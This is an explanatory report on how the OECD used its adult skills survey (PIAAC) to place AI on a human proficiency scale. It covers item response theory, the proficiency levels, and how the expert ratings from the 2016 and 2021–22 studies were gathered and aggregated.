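# Measuring AI capability with tests designed for human adult skills

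## Tests of adult skills and the idea of giving them to AI

Researchers usually measure artificial intelligence with tests that they wrote for machines. Since 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, has also used a test of ordinary adults' reading, arithmetic and problem solving, and worked out how well a computer would do on it. The result is on a scale that governments already use for their own populations. If AI reads about as well as an adult at a certain level, and a survey has counted the adults at or below that level, a government can estimate how many adults read no better than AI. Whether that estimate is valid depends a good deal on the test, which its designers built for another purpose.

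### The Survey of Adult Skills

The test is the Survey of Adult Skills, better known as PIAAC after the OECD programme that runs it, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. Each participating country draws a random sample of its residents aged 16 to 65, excluding people in institutions, and sends interviewers to their homes. According to the OECD's *The assessment frameworks for Cycle 2 of PIAAC*, the interviewer first spends about half an hour asking about schooling, work and everyday use of reading and numbers, then hands over a tablet for the test. The test takes about an hour on average but has no time limit. People answer by tapping, dragging, highlighting or entering a number, and never have to write a sentence.

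The sample includes people with only a primary education, people with doctorates, and many who have been out of school for forty years. The questions therefore avoid occupational knowledge and formal mathematical notation. Many of the reading passages come from real documents, and the designers do not fix the clumsy writing in them.

PIAAC had two predecessors, the International Adult Literacy Survey of the 1990s and the Adult Literacy and Life Skills Survey of the 2000s. PIAAC's first cycle ran from 2011 to 2018 and reached about 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*. Interviewers collected data for the second cycle in 2022 and 2023, and in December 2024 the OECD published the results, which cover about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, 27 of which had also taken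 part in the first cycle. Only Finland and Denmark had significantly improved in literacy since the first cycle, as the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) reported, and on average one adult in five could manage no more than simple texts or basic arithmetic.

Governments want findings like these so they can compare their population's skills with those of other countries, follow them over time, find gaps and design training to fill them, according to a summary of the survey from Spain's Ministry of Education. Ireland also used the survey to set a target. According to the Oireachtas (2021), the Irish parliament, a long-term government strategy aimed to cut the share of adults at Level 1 or below in numeracy from 25% to 12%, as measured by the next PIAAC. (Level 1 and "below Level 1" are the bottom two of the six bands on the OECD's 500-point scale.)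 Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, reported that the share was still 25% in that survey, though the strategy had had very little time to work before the interviews began.

The OECD also uses the data to suggest different policies for different countries. *What can policy do to support adults with low foundational skills?* recommends short, efficient courses for countries where weaker adults mostly fall just short of the threshold. For countries where the deficits are large, it recommends long, intensive teaching and a broader effort to make schooling fairer. All these uses of the data concern how many people have particular skills and which kind of teaching might help them.

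### Literacy, numeracy and problem solving

The OECD defines literacy as "accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts" to achieve one's goals, develop one's knowledge and take part in society. This is much broader than decoding words, since it includes finding the right passage and judging whether a source is credible.

A sample question in the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* uses a short passage about bread and crackers. The respondent has to tap the sentence that states the moisture level at which crackers become soft. This is easy because only the last paragraph mentions crackers, and only one sentence there mentions soft ones. In a harder question on the same passage, the respondent has to infer whether each statement in a list is true of bread, crackers or both.

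The OECD defines numeracy as "accessing, using and reasoning critically with mathematical content", in whatever form it appears, to handle the mathematical demands of adult life. One sample question shows an on-screen calculator that works out how many rolls of wallpaper a job needs. One of the values already entered is wrong, and the respondent has to find and correct it. The calculator does the arithmetic, so the question tests whether the respondent can spot an incorrect entry.

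The second cycle drew on a pool of 80 literacy and 80 numeracy questions. Twenty-five of the numeracy questions have a work setting, but only nine of the literacy questions do, and the designers excluded specialised job texts because these require background knowledge. These limits matter when a literacy score is used to judge ability at office work.

The third domain, problem solving, changed between the cycles. The first cycle tested "problem solving in technology-rich environments", which covered only problems in digital settings. A person who reasoned well but had hardly used a computer could not show it, so the test mixed problem solving with computer skills, which the OECD would have preferred to keep separate. Depending on the country, between 8% and 57% of people had no result because they lacked computer skills or familiarity with the devices. The second cycle replaced this domain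 with "adaptive problem solving", the capacity to reach a goal when no method is immediately available and the situation may change along the way. In the sample task, the respondent uses an interactive map to plan a drive that includes taking a child to school by a set time, buying groceries, and getting home by another set time. Obstacles then appear, and the respondent has to change the plan.

Literacy and numeracy results are comparable across the two cycles. According to *What PIAAC Measures*, a guide from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, problem-solving results can't be compared because both the framework and the skills differ. Tracking AI and adults over the whole period is therefore possible only in literacy and numeracy. The OECD's first study of computers in 2016 also covered problem solving, but its follow-up left that domain out.

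### Why use a human test at all

Most AI systems that now take such tests are language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Their developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions, and many also accept images. Developers and researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), includes tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone and whether two sentences mean much the same thing.

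Benchmarks rank AI systems well enough, but a minister who hears that a new model has gained five points on GLUE learns that it beats the previous model and almost nothing about what this means for clerks, pupils or the unemployed. The OECD's *Setting the stage* also points out that benchmarks exist mainly where researchers are already at work and tend to leave out tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for current systems, so many skills that matter in a job have no benchmark. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, published in June 2025, said there was still no systematic framework for measuring AI that was both understandable and relevant to policy. It offered the organisation's new AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI against human abilities, to fill the gap.

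In *Setting the stage*, the OECD gives four reasons for using a test like PIAAC. The first is that the questions are concrete. Economists had earlier asked experts whether a machine could take over whole occupations (70 of them in the best-known study, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne), so the experts had to imagine what each occupation involves. A PIAAC question leaves much less to the imagination because the text and the task are both on the page. The OECD expected this to bring experts' ratings closer together, but it did not always do so. When 11 computer scientists rated the questions in 2021, they disagreed so widely about numeracy that the OECD brought in four more who specialised in mathematical reasoning.

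The main reason to give AI these tests is that its results can be compared with people's. PIAAC has results from a quarter of a million randomly chosen adults, which other good benchmarks rarely have, even when they are just as concrete. Because PIAAC also records people's ages and occupations, an analyst can compare AI with a particular group of workers instead of an abstract "human level". The questions range from very simple to fairly hard, so the comparison can show whether AI falls behind people and roughly at what difficulty.

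The third argument is that the tests can be repeated. Researchers can give AI the same questions every few years and treat a change in the results as a change in the technology, much as they track changes in a population's skills. The last argument is that teachers and education researchers know tests of this kind, how people acquire the skills and where they use them, so they can understand a result in PIAAC's terms without training in machine learning.

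These are good reasons for wanting such a measure, but they do not show that it works, and *Setting the stage* itself names two dangers. One concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. Designers of tests for people assume that test-takers can do what nearly all people can do, such as see and use common sense. The OECD gives the example of a task that asks how many objects are in a picture, which tests counting in people but object recognition in machines. The second cycle of PIAAC includes exactly this kind of question for adults with weak numeracy.

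The other danger is overfitting to the test, which means doing well on its questions without being able to do similar tasks outside it. A related problem with language models is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A survey can usefully repeat an old question with a new sample of adults, who have almost certainly never seen it, but repeating it is risky with a model trained on a large part of the internet, because the training data may have included it.

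The OECD has since been more explicit about the limits of this comparison. *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies*, a 2024 chapter of its main report on the second cycle, argues that a few dozen completed tasks support much broader conclusions about a person than about a machine. A person's score reflects an underlying proficiency that also helps with a vast range of other tasks, and psychology gives some grounds for expecting that link to hold. The OECD thinks it is much harder to infer what else a machine can do if it has learned to imitate good human answers. How well this view fits later models is partly an empirical question. However, decades of surveys connect adults' scores to their jobs, wages and health, and that evidence does not apply to a model's score.

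### Two ways to get a score

An AI system cannot be sampled and interviewed like an adult, so researchers have to produce its score in other ways. One is to show the questions to experts and ask whether AI could answer them. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes how the OECD did this with PIAAC in 2016 and again in 2021 and 2022, and then with science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. There was no reason to expect that a system tailored to PIAAC existed, so the experts had to judge what a team could achieve by adapting the techniques of the day, rather than predict the score of a particular product. Such ratings describe the state of the field as the experts understand it.

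The other way is to give the questions to a model and mark its answers. This has become much more practical now that a single model can attempt almost any question in text or pictures, and researchers also do it with other tests for adults. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave leading models tasks adapted from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test, and found a very uneven profile relative to human norms. Direct testing produces answers that anyone can check, instead of relying on opinion, but the result is specific to one model and to how the researchers present the questions. Presentation matters for PIAAC because the second-cycle questions are interactive screens with tabs, maps and calculators. Researchers must either let the model operate these screens or convert them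 into text and images, which could make the questions easier or harder than the ones adults faced.

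## How an adult skills test turns answers into a proficiency level

Researchers need to turn a machine's answers to the PIAAC questions into a point on the OECD's scale, as the survey does with people's answers. Counting correct answers isn't enough, because two adults rarely see the same questions, and twelve right out of twenty is a better result if the questions were hard. PIAAC therefore uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that places people and questions on one scale and gives the chance that a particular person answers a particular question correctly.

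### The model

For a question with only right and wrong answers, the formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the person's ability, and b is the question's difficulty, measured in the same units. When the two are equal, P is exactly one half. The question's slope, a, measures how sharply it separates weaker people from stronger ones. If a is large, P rises from near zero to near one over a narrow range of ability, but if a is small, P rises slowly, so a fair number of weak readers get the question right and some strong ones miss it. On a graph of P against θ, each question has an S-shaped curve, with its position set by b and its steepness by a.

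The survey's statisticians estimate these numbers from the answers rather than fixing them in advance. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) explains that a question's difficulty score reflects the proportion of respondents who answer it correctly, and that a respondent's score depends on how many questions they got right and how hard those were. The statisticians use a computer to find the values of a and b that make the full set of answers most probable.

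Reusing questions from earlier surveys keeps the scale consistent over time. The OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists two questions about the same work-related text, CANCO, at 244 and 372 points. Each had the same difficulty score in the first cycle. The 128-point gap between them shows how much a question's difficulty depends on what it asks, since the text is the same.

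The model assumes that a person's chance of answering a literacy question correctly depends on a single ability, θ, and on nothing else about the person. Two people with the same θ should have the same chance on a question even if one is 20 and the other 60. Statisticians can check this against thousands of human answers in each country, but it is a much bigger assumption for a machine.

### The 67% rule

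PIAAC places each question at the point on the scale where a person with that score has a 67% chance of answering it correctly, according to the OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*. This is somewhat higher than b, the point where the chance is even. An adult who scores 300 should therefore answer about twenty out of thirty questions at 300 points correctly.

For P to be 0.67, a(θ − b) has to equal the natural logarithm of 0.67/0.33, which is 0.71, so a question's reported difficulty is b + 0.71/a. With a slope (a) of 0.035 per point, which is about right for much of the first cycle's literacy test, the reported difficulty is 20 points above b.

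The 67% rule is a convention. PIAAC's two predecessors used 80%, which with the same slope would put each question about 40 points above b. Switching to 67% therefore moved a typical question about 20 points down the scale without any change in how well adults read. For example, an adult at 250 now counts as able to do a question at 250, but the 80% rule would place that question at about 270, above the adult's level.

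An adult in the middle of Level 3 gets about a third of that level's questions wrong. That is a respectable result for a person, but an AI that reads "at Level 3" in this sense would make errors at the same rate, and few employers would want software that misread a third of its documents.

### The six levels

The OECD divides the literacy and numeracy scales into levels at 176, 226, 276, 326 and 376 points, and kept these limits for the second cycle. The table lists the literacy levels and the average share of adults at each one across the OECD countries and economies in the second cycle.

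| Level | Score | What a reader can typically do | Adults, second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | Make sense of single sentences; pick out a word or number from a very short text | 8.9% |
| 1 | 176 to under 226 | Find clearly signposted information on a single page | 17.1% |
| 2 | 226 to under 276 | Find information in a longer text or a simple website despite some distraction; make simple inferences | 31.4% |
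| 3 | 276 to under 326 | Work through long or dense texts; compare and weigh information from several places | 30.9% |
| 4 | 326 to under 376 | Read long texts on abstract or unfamiliar matters; judge subtle claims when irrelevant information is just as prominent | 10.6% |
| 5 | 376 and above | Presumably, combine several dense texts and judge how reliable their sources are | 1.1% |

The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes questions from most of these bands. One at 161 points, below Level 1, shows a short text message from a bank and asks how long an identification code is valid. One at 270, near the top of Level 2, shows a six-page recycling website whose page names give few clues to their contents, and asks how to order a recycling cart. The hardest Level 3 question, at 325, pairs an employee's account of an online course with an advertisement for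 such courses. The respondent has to decide which advertised advantages the employee's experience supports, though no sentence in the account directly matches any of them. A Level 4 question, at 362, uses an article and a blog about pedalling under one's desk at work, and asks for a statement that a particular blogger and the director of a study would both agree with.

The numeracy levels follow a similar progression. According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills* (2024), adults below Level 1 can count up to 20 objects and add small whole numbers. At Level 2 they can work out an average, and at Level 3 they can find a missing value when they know the average. Adults at Level 4 can interpret rates and ratios and judge whether a statistical conclusion is valid. The adaptive problem solving scale uses the same cut-offs but stops at Level 4.

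The table's last row includes the word "presumably" because the second cycle of the test had no literacy questions at Level 5. Such questions would have needed long and complicated sets of documents, which would have taken too much time. The OECD acknowledges that the test therefore gives no direct information on what adults at this level can do. The model puts 1.1% of adults above 376 because they did so well on easier questions. Of the first cycle's 58 literacy questions, 11 were at Level 4 and only one was at Level 5, at exactly 376. Its hardest numeracy question was at 375. The second cycle does have a much harder numeracy question, at 496, about which kind of graph best shows the relation between pilots' flying hours and their salaries.

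For the first cycle, the OECD's *Adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills* put around one adult in five at or below Level 1 in either literacy or numeracy. The OECD also put 90% at or below Level 3 in literacy, which leaves roughly 70% at Levels 2 and 3 and 10% above them. In the second cycle, 26% were at or below Level 1, 62% were at Levels 2 and 3, and 12% were above. Part of the increase at or below Level 1 comes from a change in method. The first cycle left out the roughly 1.5% of adults who knew too little of the test language to take part. In the second, such people answered a short questionnaire in their own language, the "doorstep interview", which was used to estimate their skills. They made up under 2% of respondents in the average country, too few to explain most of a rise of about six points.

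Because so many adults are at Levels 2 and 3, the level assigned to an AI system greatly affects the share of adults it is reported to match or outperform. In the second cycle, 57% of adults were at or below Level 2 in literacy and 88% were at or below Level 3. The first cycle's numeracy figures were the same. Moving a system from Level 2 to Level 3 in literacy therefore raises the share of adults at or below its level by 31 percentage points. A difference of a few points on the scale can be enough to move a system up if its score is near 276, where Level 3 begins.

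### A worked example

According to the OECD, an adult with a literacy score of 250 in the first cycle, almost exactly in the middle of Level 2, could expect to answer 92% of Level 1 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions correctly. A single curve reproduces both percentages.

Suppose that every question has a slope of 0.035 per point, and that by the 67% rule this adult answers 67% of questions at 250 correctly. For a question that is d points harder than 250, the formula becomes:

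P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.71 − 0.035d)))

The middle of Level 1 is 50 points lower, so d is −50, the inner bracket comes to 2.46 and P is 92%. For the middle of Level 3, d is 50, the bracket comes to −1.04 and P is 26%. For Level 4, d is 100, the bracket comes to −2.79 and the curve predicts a P of about 6%.

| Questions at | Curve with slope 0.035 | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 92% | 92% | 90% |
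| Level 2 | 67% | 63% | 67% |
| Level 3 | 26% | 26% | 40% |
| Level 4 | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The first cycle's actual figure for Level 4 was 9%, so the prediction is a little low. The curve is slightly too high at Level 2 because the 15 Level 2 questions in that cycle had an average difficulty of 254, where this adult has a 64% chance of answering correctly. The Level 4 questions were centred on 351, very near the middle of the band, so average difficulty doesn't explain the gap there. A slope of about 0.030 would close it. The hardest questions probably separated readers a bit less sharply than the rest, which the model allows because each question has its own a.

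In the second cycle the curve still fits well at three levels but badly at Level 3, where the OECD reports 40%. The formula gives that figure only if the slope falls to about 0.022. The Level 3 questions of 2023 apparently distinguished less well between readers at Level 2 and Level 3, the boundary where the headline is most sensitive. For comparing a machine with adults in that cycle, the OECD's table is a better source than the sentence that introduces it, which gives the first cycle's percentages. For a reader at 300, the table has 83%, 66% and 26% on Levels 2, 3 and 4, while the sentence has 90%, 68% and 29%.

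In both cycles, people's success rate falls steadily as the questions get harder, from nine in ten at Level 1 to fewer than one in ten at Level 4. An AI system's success rate may not follow the same pattern.

### Why nobody answers every question

Answering every question in the second cycle's pool would take a respondent most of a day, and much of that time would add very little information about the person's ability. In this model, the information from an answer is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P, the probability of a correct answer, is one half. For the adult at 250, a Level 4 question gives only about a quarter as much information as a Level 2 question, because a wrong answer is already fairly certain.

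The test adapts to the person. According to the OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, everyone starts with a "locator" test of eight literacy and eight numeracy questions, most of them easy. People who fail it go on only to very basic exercises, such as deciding whether a sentence makes sense. Those who pass with a low score do these exercises and then the main test, and most of those who pass with a high score go straight to the main test. The share in this last group ran from 63% in Chile to 92% in Japan and Sweden.

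In the main test, the software randomly assigns each person two of the three domains. For literacy and numeracy, it then chooses one of six small sets of questions, called testlets, based on the locator results and facts such as the person's education. Three of these testlets are easier and three are harder. The person then takes a second testlet, which can be easy, medium or hard, and people who did well on the first are more likely to get a hard one.

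A quarter of respondents receive testlets at random instead. The test is less efficient for them, but the survey needs their answers to estimate the curves. If only strong readers saw the hard questions, there would be no data on how weak readers do on them, and the slope would be largely guesswork.

### Populations, individuals and machines

With so few answers from each person, the survey can only roughly estimate any individual's ability. Suppose an adult answers questions of difficulty 200 and 250 correctly and one of difficulty 300 incorrectly. On the curve above, a person with an ability of 250 would give these answers with a probability of 0.92 × 0.67 × 0.74, or 46%. The probability peaks at 47% for an ability of about 260, which is therefore the best estimate. But it is still 33% at 225, just below Level 2, and 30% at 300, in the middle of Level 3. If all three answers were right,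 the probability would keep rising with ability, so there would be no best estimate. Real respondents answer more than three questions, which narrows the range of plausible abilities but still leaves some uncertainty.

PIAAC's *Your questions, our answers* explains that each person gets ten "plausible values" rather than a single score. These are possible scores that reflect the uncertainty about the person's ability. A computer draws them at random from the range of abilities that fit both the person's answers and their background, including education and occupation. To estimate the share of adults at Level 2, an analyst calculates it once with each set of values and averages the ten results. Over thousands of people, this is more accurate than counting everyone's best estimate, because measurement error spreads the best estimates out and would put too many people in the top and bottom levels.

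The doorstep interview is the extreme case of this approach, because its respondents answer no test questions. The survey estimates their literacy from their gender, age, education, employment, country of birth and years in the country. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a group of weak readers in the national figures, but the estimates would be indefensible as judgments of individual respondents.

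People who want an individual score need a different test, which the OECD offers online. The OECD's *Education & Skills Online Technical Documentation* (2015) says the test combines PIAAC questions with new ones, including more hard ones, and reports results on the PIAAC scale. The literacy and numeracy parts take about an hour together. Test-takers can compare their scores with those of people of the same age, education or occupation, in their own country and others. The designers validated the test only for people aged 16 to 65.

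A machine is in some ways easier to place on the scale than a person, because it doesn't tire and researchers can give it the whole pool of questions. If its answers followed the curve above, all 58 literacy questions of the first cycle would locate an ability near 300 with a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 40 for the three answers in the example. But a machine has no schooling or occupation that researchers could use to make up for missing answers, and no population of similar machines over which errors would average out, so its place on the scale has to come from its answers alone. The result also applies only to the language of the test. The OECD warns that a good reader of English living in France may do badly in French, and a machine's results could differ between languages too.

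The simplest way to assign a machine a proficiency level is to compare its percentage of correct answers with what people at each level would get on the same questions. Based on the OECD's probabilities and the mix of questions in the first cycle's literacy pool, an adult in the middle of Level 2 would answer about 40% of the pool correctly, one in the middle of Level 3 about 69%, and one in the middle of Level 4 about 89%. These percentages hold only for that pool, in which 24 of the 58 questions were at Level 3. If the pool had more easy questions, the same 69% would indicate a weaker reader. Converting a percentage to a level also works only if the machine fails mostly on the questions that people find hard.

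## How experts judged which questions AI could answer

In its 2016 and 2021–22 studies, the OECD used computer scientists' opinions of what AI could do in place of the test answers that determine a person's PIAAC level. The results therefore depend on what the experts thought they were rating and on how the OECD combined their opinions.

### The pilot of 2016

*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) reported the first study, an exploratory project for the OECD. Eleven computer scientists, joined by a few social scientists, spent two days at the Russell Sage Foundation reviewing the questions. The computer scientists' fields included language processing, reasoning, common sense, computer vision and machine learning. They answered yes, no or maybe to whether AI could answer each question. Elliott was mainly interested in techniques that researchers had demonstrated but employers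 had not yet widely adopted, since these could change the demand for skills in the following decades.

The OECD and Elliott have described the pilot's result differently. In an October 2017 article, Elliott wrote that AI techniques were close to performing at Level 3 in literacy and numeracy, which would put them at or above 89% of adults. In 2023, the OECD wrote that the same pilot had placed AI at Level 2, and that more than half of adults were at or below that level.

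The descriptions are closer than they look. When the OECD later rescored the pilot's literacy ratings, AI's score came to 71% at Level 2, 48% at Level 3 and 20% on anything harder. In the first cycle, an adult in the middle of Level 2 could expect to answer 63%, 26% and 9% of the same groups of questions, and an adult in the middle of Level 3 could expect to answer 90%, 68% and 29%. The AI of 2016 was therefore near the line between Levels 2 and 3, and either label is defensible, even though they imply very different shares of adults.

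The pilot also covered problem solving in technology-rich environments, such as judging whether a web page is reliable or managing money with a spreadsheet. Elliott analysed this domain separately from literacy and numeracy in the OECD chapter that reports the ratings, *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*. According to the OECD's later summary, the experts' ratings in this domain also resembled the performance of adults at Level 2. The problem-solving scale had only three numbered levels, so Level 2 was a better result there than in literacy. There is no later figure to compare this rating with.

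### The follow-up

Six of the eleven experts returned in 2021, and the OECD recruited five new ones, mostly on the first group's recommendation. They rated 113 questions, 57 in literacy (one fewer than the first cycle's full pool) and 56 in numeracy. The experts received the test a week before an online survey opened and had two weeks to complete the survey. For each question, they rated whether AI could answer it in steps of 25%, from 0% for a firm no to 100% for a firm yes, with 50% for "Maybe", or answered "Don't know".

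These percentages mix ability with confidence. An expert who chose 75% thought that AI could probably answer the question, not that it would succeed three times in four. An expert who was sure that a system would get a question right on half of its attempts had no good way to say so, because 50% meant "Maybe".

The OECD asked the experts to suppose that a research team had one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. The team could, for example, train a system on similar questions or program in knowledge about charts and tables. It could not invent new techniques, since the experts were to consider only those already well covered in the research literature. The OECD also told them to imagine two systems, one for all the literacy questions and one for all the numeracy questions, and this instruction turned out to matter more than the budget.

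Ten days after the survey, the experts met online for four hours. Each had a sheet showing their own ratings next to the group's average, and they focused on the questions they had disagreed on most. The OECD modelled this procedure on the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings independently and anonymously, see how the group rated, and then rate again until they roughly agree. The experts could reopen the survey after the meeting and change their answers, but none of the eleven did, so the discussion helps explain their disagreements but did not reduce them.

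### Voting and averaging

The two studies also combined the ratings differently, according to a note in the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*. Elliott averaged the experts' ratings on each question, then averaged the results across questions. In the follow-up, the OECD counted a question as one AI could answer if more than half of the experts with a definite opinion thought it could. The OECD left out questions without a majority, and AI's score was the share of the remaining questions that it could answer.

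Suppose that 15 experts rate a test, and that nine say yes to every question and six say no to every question. Averaging their ratings gives AI a score of 60%, but a majority vote gives it 100%, because most of the experts said yes to every question. If two of the nine change their answers to no, the average falls to 47% and the majority-vote score falls to zero.

Both rules give the same result when the experts agree. If all 15 say yes to the same 60% of the questions and no to the rest, both rules give 60%.

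The OECD preferred voting to averaging because the result is easier to interpret and uses only questions on which a majority of experts agreed, though it admitted that voting ignores minority opinions. It also pointed out that when experts split evenly between a firm yes and a firm no, the average is 50%, which looks like middling ability but reflects disagreement.

Which rule is better depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether existing software can read a certain kind of bar chart, the majority view is a reasonable guess. But they may be rating different things. In the example, the nine might have imagined a separate tool for each question and the six a single system for the whole test. Under voting, the score of the separate tools would then be presented as the score of AI in general, and the average of 60% would describe neither kind of system.

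The OECD could also count hesitant answers in three ways. The simplest counts 25% as no and 75% as yes, and ignores "Maybe". The second gives these hesitant votes three quarters of the weight of a firm vote, and the third also counts "Maybe" as half a yes. Weighting makes majorities harder to reach. For example, six hesitant yes votes are worth 4.5 and five firm no votes are worth 5, so neither side has more than half of the eleven, and the question is dropped. The choice had little effect on the overall literacy score, which was 80%, 81% or 83%, according to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*. In numeracy, the three versions gave 66%, 67% and 73%.

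### Literacy

The table shows the results of the simplest version, from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*. It also shows the number of questions on which at least two thirds of the experts with a definite opinion agreed.

| Difficulty of questions | Literacy: AI can answer | Literacy: two thirds agree | Numeracy: AI can answer | Numeracy: two thirds agree |
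|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 7 of 7 | 67% | 2 of 9 |
| Level 2 | 93% | 14 of 15 | 75% | 11 of 21 |
| Level 3 | 68% | 20 of 23 | 63% | 4 of 20 |
| Level 4 and above | 70% | 7 of 12 | 40% | 1 of 6 |
| All | 80% | 48 of 57 | 66% | 18 of 56 |

The literacy score of 80% corresponds to 43 of the 54 questions that had a majority. If AI had failed the three remaining questions, its score would have been 75%, and if it had passed them, 81%. The OECD expected an average adult to answer 50% of the literacy questions correctly, an adult at Level 3 to answer 67%, and one at Level 4 to answer 86%.

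The OECD concluded that AI could perform roughly like an adult at Level 3. On questions up to Level 3, the experts' ratings of 93% and 68% nearly match the 90% and 68% expected of an adult in the middle of that level. But on the hardest questions the experts gave AI 70%, while such an adult would get only about 29%. If the experts were right, AI could answer Level 4 questions about as well as Level 3 questions, whereas people do worse at Level 4.

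We can't conclude much from that, though, because the 70% represents seven questions out of ten, so one changed result would move it by ten points. When the OECD counted only questions with two-thirds agreement, the score at this level rose to 86%, or six out of seven. When it also gave hesitant votes less weight, only two of the twelve hardest questions were left.

The rest of the literacy result is more reliable. On average, 78% of the experts with a definite opinion agreed with the majority on each question. About a fifth of all ratings were "Maybe" or "Don't know", but excluding questions with three or more of these ratings barely changed the results, apart from a somewhat lower score on the harder questions. Individual experts still differed a good deal. By the simplest count, the most pessimistic thought AI could answer 46% of the questions, and the most optimistic thought it could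 answer all of them.

For comparison, the OECD rescored the 2016 pilot by majority vote. By this measure, AI's overall literacy score rose from 55% to 80%. The score on the easiest questions was already 100%, and the largest increase was at Level 4 and above, from 20% to 70%. That increase amounts to only about five questions, and it is smaller if the ratings are averaged.

The OECD called the rise in the experts' average ratings significant, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed, was 0.08, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility of a rise. A two-sided test on the same numbers would give about 0.15. A rise is still plausible given the progress in AI at the time. In 2018 researchers introduced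 large language models such as GPT and BERT, which had learned from far more text than earlier systems, and scores on many language benchmarks rose quickly.

The ratings of the six people who took part both times are better evidence, because a change in them can't be due to a change of panel. Five of the six rated AI higher in literacy in 2021 than in 2016, and by majority vote their overall score for it rose from 48% to 85%. The exception was Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing at the University of Memphis. Rus explained in the discussion that the lower ratings in 2021 came from assuming a more general system, one that would handle literacy tasks as flexibly as a person, and did not reflect a lower opinion of the technology.

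### Narrow tools and general systems

Other experts differed in the same way without noticing. The OECD had asked for one system per domain, but computer scientists were used to building a system for a narrow task and training it on many examples of that task. Some therefore treated each question, or group of similar questions, as a separate problem. Others rated a system that could handle everything in the domain, including similar tasks outside the test.

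In literacy, the experts' ratings depended on how much understanding they thought a question required. A program can sometimes find the right sentence in a text by looking for wording similar to the question's. Experts who thought this "shallow" processing was good enough gave high ratings. Those who wanted a system that could handle the whole test, and others like it, thought it would have to interpret the text's meaning, and they rated AI lower.

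The experts also split evenly on several questions with graphs. One Level 2 question showed a short financial article with two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a different measure. The respondent had to name two countries whose values on one measure fell within a given range, which required picking the right chart and reading its bars. The article was irrelevant. Both sides agreed that charts were still difficult for AI. The optimists argued that a team could train a system on enough similar charts within the year and the budget. The pessimists replied that no general system could yet answer arithmetic questions posed in words while also reading graphs and images, and that $1 million would not buy the breakthroughs needed to build one.

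Some optimists thought that a budget of more than $10 million would be enough for AI to master the whole literacy test, while the pessimists did not think money was the obstacle. Both groups generally agreed, however, that a system trained on enough similar questions could solve most of the literacy questions one at a time but would have no practical use outside PIAAC. They also agreed that AI could not yet take the entire test as well as a highly skilled reader. A policymaker who saw only the 80% figure would not have known about either limitation.

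The numeracy questions made the problem worse because they came in more formats, including maps, tables, photographs and graphs. One Level 2 question showed a logbook of a salesperson's work trips and asked how much the employer should reimburse for the last one. The respondent had to multiply the miles by a rate per mile and add a fixed daily amount. None of the experts doubted that a computer could do this arithmetic, but they disagreed about how to rate the question. One group rated it highly, saying that developers could train an existing question-answering system on similar tables. Another group had much the same technology in mind and accepted that it might work for the logbook, but rated the question low because they doubted that anyone could combine it with solutions to all the other questions in a single system.

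### How far the numeracy experts disagreed

After this discussion the OECD rewrote its instructions. The new version included a description of the skills PIAAC is supposed to measure, nine sample questions, and a request that experts describe a single system for the whole domain before rating it. In September 2022 the OECD had four specialists in mathematical reasoning, chosen mostly for their publications, use these instructions to rate the numeracy questions again. One was very negative, one mostly positive, and two in between. Their group rating was within 12 percentage points of the original eleven experts' rating at Level 2 and slightly higher at the other levels.

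The four experts found the task clear, so confusion about narrow and general systems can't explain why their ratings differed. They agreed about the current technology and its likely progress, but disagreed about whether to count advances expected during the imaginary year of preparation. Research on mathematical reasoning was moving fast in 2022, with new systems such as Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on quantitative problems. The three experts who gave middling or high ratings reasoned that AI was so close to solving the test that a development project would succeed within the year. The most negative expert also expected success within a year, but rated the techniques as they stood, which could not yet solve the test. The OECD concluded that future instructions should use a shorter period.

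Among all 15 experts, at least two thirds agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, and on only three when hesitant votes were given less weight. The average majority was 62%, about what random voting would produce. Each question had about 13 votes after leaving out "Maybe" and "Don't know", and if 13 people voted by tossing coins, the larger side would have 61% of the votes on average. The experts agreed more on literacy, where the average majority was 78%. With about nine definite votes per literacy question, coin tosses would give 64%.

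Many of the numeracy experts gave similar ratings across the questions. Five had average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four between 80% and 100%. These two groups nearly cancelled each other out, so the result on each question depended mostly on the six experts in between, and often on a single vote. Experts were also more confident about numeracy than about literacy, with only 12% of numeracy ratings "Maybe" or "Don't know". The OECD suggested that more research on the subject had given experts firmer opinions without bringing them closer to agreement.

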